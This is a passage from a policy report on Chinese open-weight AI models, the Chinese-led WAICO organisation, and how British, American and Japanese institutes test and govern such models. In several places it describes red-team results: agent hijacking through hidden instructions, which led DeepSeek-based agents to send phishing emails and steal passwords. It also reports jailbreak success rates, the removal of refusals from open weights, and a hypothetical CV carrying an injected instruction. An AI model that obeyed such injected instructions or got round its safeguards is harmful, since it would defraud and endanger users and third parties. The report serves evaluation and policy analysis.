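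A government may favour rules that suit the models it uses even if it has made no deal with the country that supplies them. A ministry that runs the Chinese model Qwen has a reason to oppose any rule that Qwen would break, such as a requirement to use only models whose training data inspectors can examine. Because most American open-weight models would also break that rule, this pressure is more likely to produce rules that suit open-weight models in general than rules that suit China. France's defence of Mistral in the AI Act negotiations worked in much the same way.

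In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) see a greater danger. They argue that the spread of cheap Chinese models risks entrenching Chinese standards, which would make exporting easier for Chinese companies and more expensive for American ones. They also describe a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. A foreign regulator that copied the whole benchmark would adopt a political rule along with the technical ones. However, running Qwen does not require the regulator to use the benchmark.

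Institutions could lead governments from using a country's models to accepting its rules by offering models, training and standards together. An official who learns to inspect AI systems on a course in Shanghai, using Chinese tests and a Chinese model, may well use the same tests at home. This seems the most plausible of the three routes, and China has begun to build an organisation that could offer this combination.

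### China's programme in its own texts

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission, gives development and security equal weight. Under the initiative, companies that supply AI abroad should respect the recipient country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The initiative also opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies, calls for risk-based testing, and supports UN talks on an international AI body.

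A capacity-building plan followed in September 2024. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes it as a foreign ministry programme for sharing open-weight models, expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries. The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 puts the UN at the centre and encourages open-source cooperation and work on standards through existing international bodies. It also says developing countries should pursue AI in line with their own conditions. Wang points out that it covers privacy but not freedom of expression or access to information.

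These texts require very little of foreign governments. Their main norm is that each state decides for itself how to govern AI, which most governments, especially authoritarian ones, already believed. A government that endorses it may therefore not have changed its mind. Wang worries that the norm helps governments justify controlling what people can say or read. That would be a real effect, but it would come from China supporting what those governments already wanted.

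### WAICO's members and its first months

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The signatories include Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ethiopia. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 as Global South countries, although Russia is not usually considered one.

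Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the organisation had 38 founding members.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) summarises the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. The summary does not mention voting rules, a budget or any duty for members to change their laws. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical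 standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. When China first proposed the organisation, a foreign ministry official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Chatham House reports that the places will go through cooperation centres linked to groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Many countries in those groups have not joined WAICO, so its 37 foreign members will share fewer than 1,000 places a year, or less than about 27 each. Even so, 27 officials could matter in a country whose AI regulator employs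 ten people.

Since July WAICO has mostly been setting itself up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first member to do so. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as still preparing to become fully operational. There is no sign yet that it has published a standard or guideline, so it can't have changed any country's rules through its own work. China's promise of easier export terms for members is the nearest thing to a concrete benefit of joining.

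### The UN bodies and the American position

Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that China describes WAICO as a supplement to the UN, and the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

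General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) set the terms for two new UN bodies on AI, neither of which can bind a government. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. Their preliminary report, published in July 2026, was intended as a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Governments and others discuss such evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

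The United States still objected. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

Many American allies supported the panel in that vote, and it is very unlikely that they did so because their companies use Qwen. Not every disagreement with Washington should therefore be counted as a success for Beijing.

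The US government prefers groups that it leads and whose members it can choose. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes WAICO as a response to one such group, Pax Silica, which deals mainly with chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by July. The American AI Exports Program also combines technology with standards, much as critics expect WAICO to do.

### Whether users joined, and whether joiners were already friends

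Belarus, Cuba and Russia, which have the highest DeepSeek shares outside China in Microsoft's estimates, all became founding members of WAICO. But they were close to China long before DeepSeek existed, so their membership may reflect those ties rather than their use of DeepSeek.

An older vote shows how far this applies to other members. In October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the UN Human Rights Council voted on whether to debate a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. China opposed the debate and won by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. At least 11 of WAICO's foreign founders sat on the Council at the time:

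| Vote on debating Xinjiang, October 2022 | Later WAICO founders | Other foreign members of the Council |
|---|---|---|
| With China | 9 | 9 |
| Abstained | 2 | 9 |
| Against China | 0 | 17 |

The nine founders that voted with China were Cameroon, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Senegal, Sudan, Uzbekistan and Venezuela. Brazil and Malaysia abstained. The vote was about human rights rather than AI, and 11 countries is a small sample, but the result suggests that WAICO recruited mostly from governments that already avoided opposing Beijing.

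Support for China's AI diplomacy came before most foreign use of its models. In July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States.

Selection can make models appear to influence governments when they do not, because friendly governments may be more likely both to use a country's models and to accept its rules. Suppose 100 of 200 countries are friendly to China. Sixty of the friendly countries use Chinese models heavily, as do 20 of the others. Half of the friendly countries and a tenth of the others join a Chinese-led organisation, at the same rates whether or not they use Chinese models heavily. Of the 80 heavy users, 32 join (40 per cent), compared with 28 of the other 120 countries (23 per cent), although the models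 changed no government's decision.

A fair comparison would need countries that had similar voting records, trade and sanctions before 2023. Nobody appears to have made one, and there is little good data on how much each country uses the models.

Georgia's shift toward China and away from the West was under way well before Chinese AI models could have had much to do with it. In 2022 its government was applying to join the European Union, and few people would have expected it to become a member of a Chinese-led organisation. It signed a strategic partnership with China in July 2023, and its relations with Brussels and Washington broke down over the following year.

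The United States is evidence against the influence argument. American companies use Chinese models widely, and politicians in Washington responded by trying to restrict them. Heavy use can evidently make a government more suspicious of a supplier. Supporters of the argument can fairly answer that the United States is China's main rival and has its own models.

A vote in November 2026 may provide better data. A UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by a margin of 20 votes, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Some Western countries disliked the resolution's language on open exchange of technology. The full Assembly will consider it in December. If the Assembly records how each country votes, researchers could compare those votes with use of Chinese models, provided they also account for how the countries voted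 on past Russian proposals.

### The AI laws that members wrote

The laws governments write are better evidence than the organisations they join, because writing a law takes more work than joining an organisation, and a law is harder to ignore. Three WAICO founders have drafted or passed broad AI laws, and all three borrowed heavily from the European Union.

Kazakhstan adopted an AI law in November 2025 that sorts systems by risk and bans practices such as social scoring. Vietnam's legislature passed its own risk-based law a month later. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that also follows the European approach, with stricter duties for riskier systems. European open-weight models had a small fraction of the downloads of Chinese ones.

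The EU had a finished law when other governments were looking for one to copy. It also has a large market, so companies abroad often follow its rules anyway. Neither advantage depends on supplying the models.

China has also influenced digital laws abroad without supplying AI models. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, which requires companies to store some data locally and remove content the state objects to, reminded many critics of the law China had brought into force a year earlier. The two governments have similar political systems and similar reasons to control the internet. Those reasons and the availability of China's text seem to have been enough to influence Vietnam's law.

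Adopting Chinese models could still influence these countries' rules later. Parliaments started work on these laws before Chinese open-weight models were widely used, and officials have yet to write the regulations and guidance that will contain most of the practical detail.

### Singapore

Singapore's public AI programme built a version of its SEA-LION model on Qwen in November 2025, with Alibaba's help. If using a country's models makes a government more likely to accept that country's rules, Singapore should show at least some movement towards China's.

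A month after the release, Singapore joined Pax Silica. The official announcements and news reports of WAICO's signings do not name Singapore as a founder. Its work on AI rules also leans towards international and American frameworks. In 2023 the government matched its AI Verify testing framework to NIST's risk management framework so that companies could use one set of checks for both. Singapore has also kept working with Chinese researchers, and in 2025 it brought them together with Americans and others to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

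Singapore shows that a government can adopt a country's models without accepting its rules. It evidently regards choosing a base model and choosing rules as separate decisions. But Singapore is unusually able to keep them separate, because it has money, skilled engineers, a Gemma version of the same model and a civil service that has written AI guidance since 2019. A poorer government that relied on a Chinese company to install and explain its systems might find this harder.

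### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Western governments had a similar argument ten years earlier about the Chinese-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China proposed in 2013 and 21 countries agreed to set up in October 2014. Critics, above all in Washington, predicted that it would lend with weak protection for the environment and displaced people, tolerate corruption and serve Chinese foreign policy. The Obama administration urged allies to stay out. Britain applied to join anyway in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank had 57 founding members.

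The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's rules turned out to be fairly conventional. A former World Bank lawyer helped draft its charter, and the environmental and social requirements its board approved in February 2016 closely resembled the World Bank's. Companies from any country may compete for its contracts. Three of its first four loans were for joint projects with older development banks, and it relied on those banks' safeguards for these projects.

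China has about 26 per cent of the bank's votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need a three-quarters majority. Campaign groups have criticised the bank for disclosing too little and making it hard to complain. In 2023 its Canadian communications chief resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this, and Canada suspended its dealings with it. Still, the early prediction of a race to the bottom in lending standards was mostly wrong.

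India has borrowed more from the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank than any other country. It has also refused to join China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and in 2020 it fought Chinese troops on the two countries' disputed border and banned TikTok. Since billions of dollars in loans did not persuade India to adopt China's positions, free AI models seem unlikely to do so.

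The AIIB's standards are a less reliable guide to WAICO's. The AIIB was pushed towards existing rules because it needed a top credit rating to borrow cheaply, as well as experienced staff and rich members who would not join a bank with poor safeguards. WAICO has no bondholders to satisfy, and no major Western government is among its known founders. Its members may have little reason to object if it produces standards that suit Chinese companies or present political control as safety. But WAICO has no known way to make a member follow a guideline, whereas the AIIB can refuse a loan to a borrower that breaks its rules.

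### Influence over undecided governments

Chatham House's version of the influence argument avoids most of these objections. It holds that China's push to lead on AI governance would "lack traction" without impressive models, and that the models' popularity supports China's bid to draft rules through WAICO. On this view, the models make China a credible host without having to change any government's mind about the rules, and ministers come to its meetings because they think a country that can build Kimi K3 probably knows something about governing AI.

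Such influence would be strongest on questions that governments have not yet considered. Few countries have a position on how to test a chatbot in Hausa or what a hospital should record when an AI system makes a mistake. If WAICO offers a free test, a model to try it on and someone to explain it, a small regulator may accept all three because it would otherwise have to write its own test. The American refusal to take part in global governance makes this more likely. The effect would hardly show in UN votes, and by the time it appeared in national regulations it could be hard to reverse.

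This forecast is reasonable, but so far little evidence supports it beyond the models and a signed agreement. The evidence would be stronger if WAICO published a standard and members with no history of siding with China wrote that standard into their own rules.

The recipients also have their own plans. Kazakhstan and Malaysia each took what they wanted from both China and the United States, and seem to have given up little in return. Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership at the launch of WAICO and said the organization could become a leading international institution. The previous November, his government had agreed to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips and had adopted its European-style law. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 that included promises to cooperate on export controls, then became a founder of WAICO nine months later.

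Competition between the United States and China gives governments that adopt their models more bargaining power. Each supplier offers more training places, more chips and easier export terms when it fears losing a country to its rival. Zweifel-Keegan doubts how much autonomy open models will give recipients, because their economies would still depend on design and hardware requirements set by China. That doubt is reasonable for a country that also gets its chips, cloud services and engineers from China. But a country that only downloads the weights can run them on American chips, regulate them under a European-style law and still send its officials to Shanghai for training.

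## What open releases change about who tests AI models and by what standard

A small regulator that uses a Chinese test for chatbots also adopts Chinese officials' idea of what a safe chatbot is. If a model's weights are published, the regulator, like anyone else who has them, can instead test the model independently, but publication also makes it harder to do anything about a model that fails.

### What an evaluator can do with the weights

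A company can change a hosted model at any time by swapping the model, adding a filter or rewriting its standing instructions, but a downloaded weights file stays the same. Two laboratories can confirm that they have the same file by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from its contents. Their results may still differ a little, because word selection is partly random and chips round numbers differently. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American centre CAISI, describes a typical procedure. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked.

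CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test its open-weight model. It tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers, which a developer can refuse. In 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Testing a model through its developer's service also reveals the questions to the developer, so a secret test becomes less secret each time it is used.

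With the weights, evaluators can also record a model's internal activity or train it further to draw out abilities it doesn't normally show. One study recorded Qwen2.5's internal activity and found that the model treats Chinese politics differently. Evaluators can also remove a model's refusals to see what an attacker would get. CAISI didn't remove GLM-5.2's refusals, so its results understate how easily someone could misuse the model.

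Kimi K3 shows how access affects testing. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which reports that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which left a wider margin of error than for any other model in the comparison.

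Having access to a model doesn't guarantee that a test of it is accurate. In October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. A model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and a program runs the code and awards up to 16 points. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute's staff read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, which mostly affected whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning. Its average rose to 8.34, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A tester who published the first score without checking the logs would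 have led the public to underestimate a dangerous model. The institute could not say which of the three changes mattered most.

### What it loses

An open-weight model has no single version to certify. CAISI tested a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 because that seemed to be the version Z.ai served. A bank might compress it further, and compression brought back the censorship that Perplexity had trained out of R1. Fine-tuning changes the model more. A certificate could identify one file by its checksum, but users could still run a different one.

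No single developer is accountable for the derivatives of an open-weight model. Moonshot, for example, may not know that a company has built a derivative of Kimi, and that company may not know how Moonshot trained the original.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that fails a test after release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 with a warning that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says it did this with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after the release, Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past the safeguards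 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, but outsiders can check its claim because the weights are public. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out.

Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, no government could have blocked foreigners' access to it the way Washington had blocked their access to Fable 5 in June.

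### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The 2025 AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI's first report, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out that September. It used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version of R1, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

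The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini did comparable work for 35 per cent less. DeepSeek did much worse on security. In a hijacking test, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed such instructions 12 times as often as those built on the leading American models, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals, that model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives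 as the American models.

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. The model scored 40 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5, but it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. CAISI also found that Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points, compared with about 7 per cent in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. That made Kimi about as censored in Chinese as the later version of R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI tested both models on an enlarged set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with those in the September report.

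When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it combined results from nine benchmarks into one score, using a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

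The method treats all tasks as measures of one general ability, so its result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. V4 Pro was roughly level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but matched an eight-month-old one on CAISI's. The eight-month figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, so developers could hardly have trained on those two. A different list chosen just as honestly could still have given a different answer.

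The assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 put several of these models side by side:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | not tested | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32%, estimated | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs; private) | 43.8% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
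| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.6% | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.1% | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |

The models are hard to tell apart on science and mathematics, where nearly all of them score above 90 per cent. The American models lead in hacking and on the private programming test.

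GLM-5.2 did far better on security than DeepSeek's models had. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. However, attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model worked better on GLM-5.2 than on closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

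When CAISI compared safeguards, it left the American companies' extra filters on and added none to the Chinese models. That comparison is sensible for someone choosing between renting GPT-5.5 and running GLM-5.2 without added filters, but poor for a company that would add its own. It also doesn't show whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully. CAISI would have to test every model without filters to find that out.

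The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but it never managed to run any code the attacker chooses, which is the most serious result. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and its builders had included a route for the attacker to find.

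GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking and scored it at about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with the 8.7 Z.ai had reported. The Japanese institute's score was lower, at 8.34, probably in part because it allowed only one attempt at each task, while CAISI counted the best of three. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

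### Whether a rival's tester can set a trusted norm

CAISI's political instructions give other governments good reason to be wary. Its mission, as stated in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing "adversary" systems, guarding against foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The centre's new name dates from autumn 2026, after President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) said one of the centre's aims was to shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

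A testing body with those aims could mislead people through its choice of what to measure, even if all its results were accurate. CAISI's tests of state narratives checked for the Chinese Communist Party's claims but not for the US government's. Private benchmarks add to the problem because outsiders can't rerun them, an objection Winsome Marketing raised about the DeepSeek report. CAISI is also part of NIST, which approved a flawed random number generator from the NSA. That approval made allied delegates suspicious of later American proposals.

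CAISI's technical reports are fairer than the way they are presented, though. They include results an office would have left out if it only wanted to frighten customers away from Chinese models. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding the opposite for DeepSeek in 2025. It also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking.

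Outsiders can also check much of the testing. After the Japanese institute fixed its settings, GLM-5.2 earned 21.0 per cent of the available points in its ExploitBench test, close to the 21.4 per cent CAISI had reported. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that British researchers using their own 70 hacking tasks found GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, as CAISI had. A ministry in Jakarta can therefore believe CAISI's hacking scores without trusting the US Commerce Department, but it has less reason to accept the department's view of which political answers count as a defect.

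### Britain, the network and China

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the science ministry and has no power to block a model's release. For its study of open models, AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. An American model could have qualified on the same terms, so the choice is easier to defend abroad than an order to study adversaries' models would be.

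Britain has also spread a standard by giving software away. The institute publishes Inspect, a program for testing AI models, and CAISI used it to evaluate V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Inspect spread because testers found it useful, much as OpenAI's request format spread among developers.

An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method changed the scores. A larger group later tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay. All three models had published weights, so each institute could run its own copy. The network has since changed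 its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement, according to NIST.

China was not one of those members. In February 2025 it presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. China's legally binding tests are still the Cyberspace Administration's, which apply to both open and closed models and mostly assess content.

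A national standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version warns that a defect in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can use published models to train malicious ones. It also discusses biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control, which concern Western institutes too. But the framework is guidance, so a company faces no penalty just for ignoring it. Concordia AI, the Beijing group that worked with Z.ai on managing open-weight risks, has run a public monitoring project since late 2025 that tests Chinese, American and European models for several of these dangers.

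### The EU's lighter rules for open models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, including by publishing the weights on a site that Europeans can use. Every such company needs a policy for complying with copyright law and has to publish a summary of its training data. Most also have to write technical documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on the model. The Act waives the documentation for models under a free and open licence, on the reasoning that people can inspect those models themselves.

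The waiver does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The rule of six operations per token for each active parameter puts Switzerland's larger Apertus model at about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. By the same rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross it after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used nearly that many for the much smaller Kimi K2, so its K3 models are almost certainly above the threshold.

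Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the new one if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Cursor says it put about three times as much computing into Composer 2 as went into the base model, so it would count as the provider of a new model in Europe. Most companies that fine-tune a model use a tiny fraction of the limit. Some developers, including Tencent, have published models under licences that exclude the EU. If a company builds such a model into a product for Europeans anyway, it takes on the developer's duties under the guidelines.

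The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can test a model itself, fine the developer and order its withdrawal from the European market. A withdrawal order would remove the official download page but not existing copies.

None of these authorities formally recognises another's results. The British and American institutes issue no certificates for foreign regulators to accept, although European officials may read a CAISI report as evidence. Passing the Cyberspace Administration's assessment gives a model no standing in the European Union. In the United States, CAISI has agreed to support evaluations for federal purchasing, which could eventually give its results some practical force.

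### A Brazilian company selling in Europe

Suppose a company in São Paulo fine-tunes Kimi K3 to rank job applications, runs it on an American cloud, and sells the service to a retailer in Portugal. The EU's AI Act classifies such software as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027.

| Who | What EU law requires | Who tests |
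|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Risk assessment and adversarial testing of Kimi K3 | Moonshot, and the Commission if it chooses |
| The Brazilian company | Checks on accuracy, data and human oversight, once the duties apply | The company itself |
| The American cloud company | Nothing specific to this model | Nobody |
| The Portuguese retailer | Human supervision and notice to applicants, once the duties apply | Nobody, though it must monitor the tool in use |

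The Brazilian company assesses its own product because the Act doesn't require an outside inspector for hiring software, but the company will have trouble documenting the base model. NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 on its platform, notes that Moonshot's published description does not disclose the training datasets or how Moonshot collected and labelled them. Since K3 is above the systemic-risk line, Moonshot owes some documentation to companies that build on it, but a small firm in São Paulo can do little to make Moonshot provide it.

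Other countries' tests cover little of the product. The British and American institutes tested the original K3, and only for hacking. Chinese regulators assess the chatbot that Moonshot offers in China, but export registration under Announcement No. 48 involves no safety test. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in 2024 would also treat hiring tools as high-risk. Data protection law in Brazil and the EU gives job applicants some rights over automated decisions, but doesn't require anyone to test the model beforehand.

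Moonshot tests the original model for dangerous abilities, and the Brazilian company tests whether its version ranks applicants accurately, but nobody has to check whether fine-tuning weakened K3's refusals or made it easier to hijack. Weaker refusals matter little here, because a criminal can download K3 directly. Hijacking matters more, since an applicant could hide an instruction to the model in a CV.

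### Testing at home or certifying by bloc

Some people hope that open weights will let small countries test models for themselves. Money is a smaller obstacle than skill. The Japanese institute put the cost of running GLM-5.3 through all 41 ExploitBench tasks at $679 and the running time at about 74 hours. A country that couldn't buy the hardware for a very large model could rent it for a week. The institute's first result shows how scarce skill is, and building a new hacking or biology benchmark takes specialists whom most small governments don't employ.

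Small countries are more likely to succeed with tests that no large institute will run for them. Kenyan health officials know what patients ask in Swahili and which answers are dangerous, and they can use a free testing program like Inspect to put those questions to ten models. Moonshot and Meta wouldn't have to fix any problems the officials found, but the health ministry could use the results to choose a model.

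The competing forecast is that each bloc will certify its own models. This has partly happened for political content. China's regulators require models to refuse some political questions, while CAISI counts such refusals as a flaw and the US government has a neutrality rule for the models it buys. A developer would find it very hard to satisfy both governments with the same defaults. The EU's rules deal mostly with risk and documentation.

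Measurements of hacking ability, by contrast, are converging. American and Japanese officials and a Chinese company have all reported results for GLM-5.3 on the same university benchmark, and their figures are fairly close. Governments will probably share many of their tests but keep separate certificates, because each wants to decide what its own public may use. Open weights make shared testing possible even between governments that don't trust each other. For example, a Chinese institute could run ExploitBench on Amazon's Ergo, publish the settings and let CAISI check the score.

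## What state-backed open releases mean for AI safety agreements

Rival governments can run the same test on a published model and compare scores. An agreement to keep dangerous models from the public is harder to reach, because it works only if the parties control every such model.

### Four kinds of agreement

Governments or companies can make four kinds of promises to each other about AI safety. They can promise to share information, such as warnings about accidents, or to test models before release. They can also promise to withhold models with some dangerous ability from the public for a time, or to limit training, usually by capping the computing power that goes into one model.

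| Agreement | If a party publishes weights | If an outsider publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | The other party can test the model itself, but the developer can't see later misuse | The parties can still warn each other |
| Test before release | Testing has to cover what others could turn the model into | Users can pick an untested model, and companies that wait lose customers |
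| Withhold a capability | The party has broken its promise for good | The promise stands but protects nobody |
| Limit training | Others can carry on training from the published model | Parties that respect the limit may lose their lead |

Open releases weaken agreements to share information less than they weaken other AI safety agreements. If Chinese officials warn Washington about an open-weight model from Z.ai, American testers can download it and check the warning the same day, whereas with a closed model they would have to rely on China's account. But when criminals later run the open model on their own machines, Z.ai has no logs to share.

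Testing before release still makes sense for open-weight models, but it has to cover more. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter after launch, so testers can concentrate on the product customers will get. Before an open-weight model is published, testers have to find out what it can do once somebody has removed its refusals and trained it further on material such as attack code.

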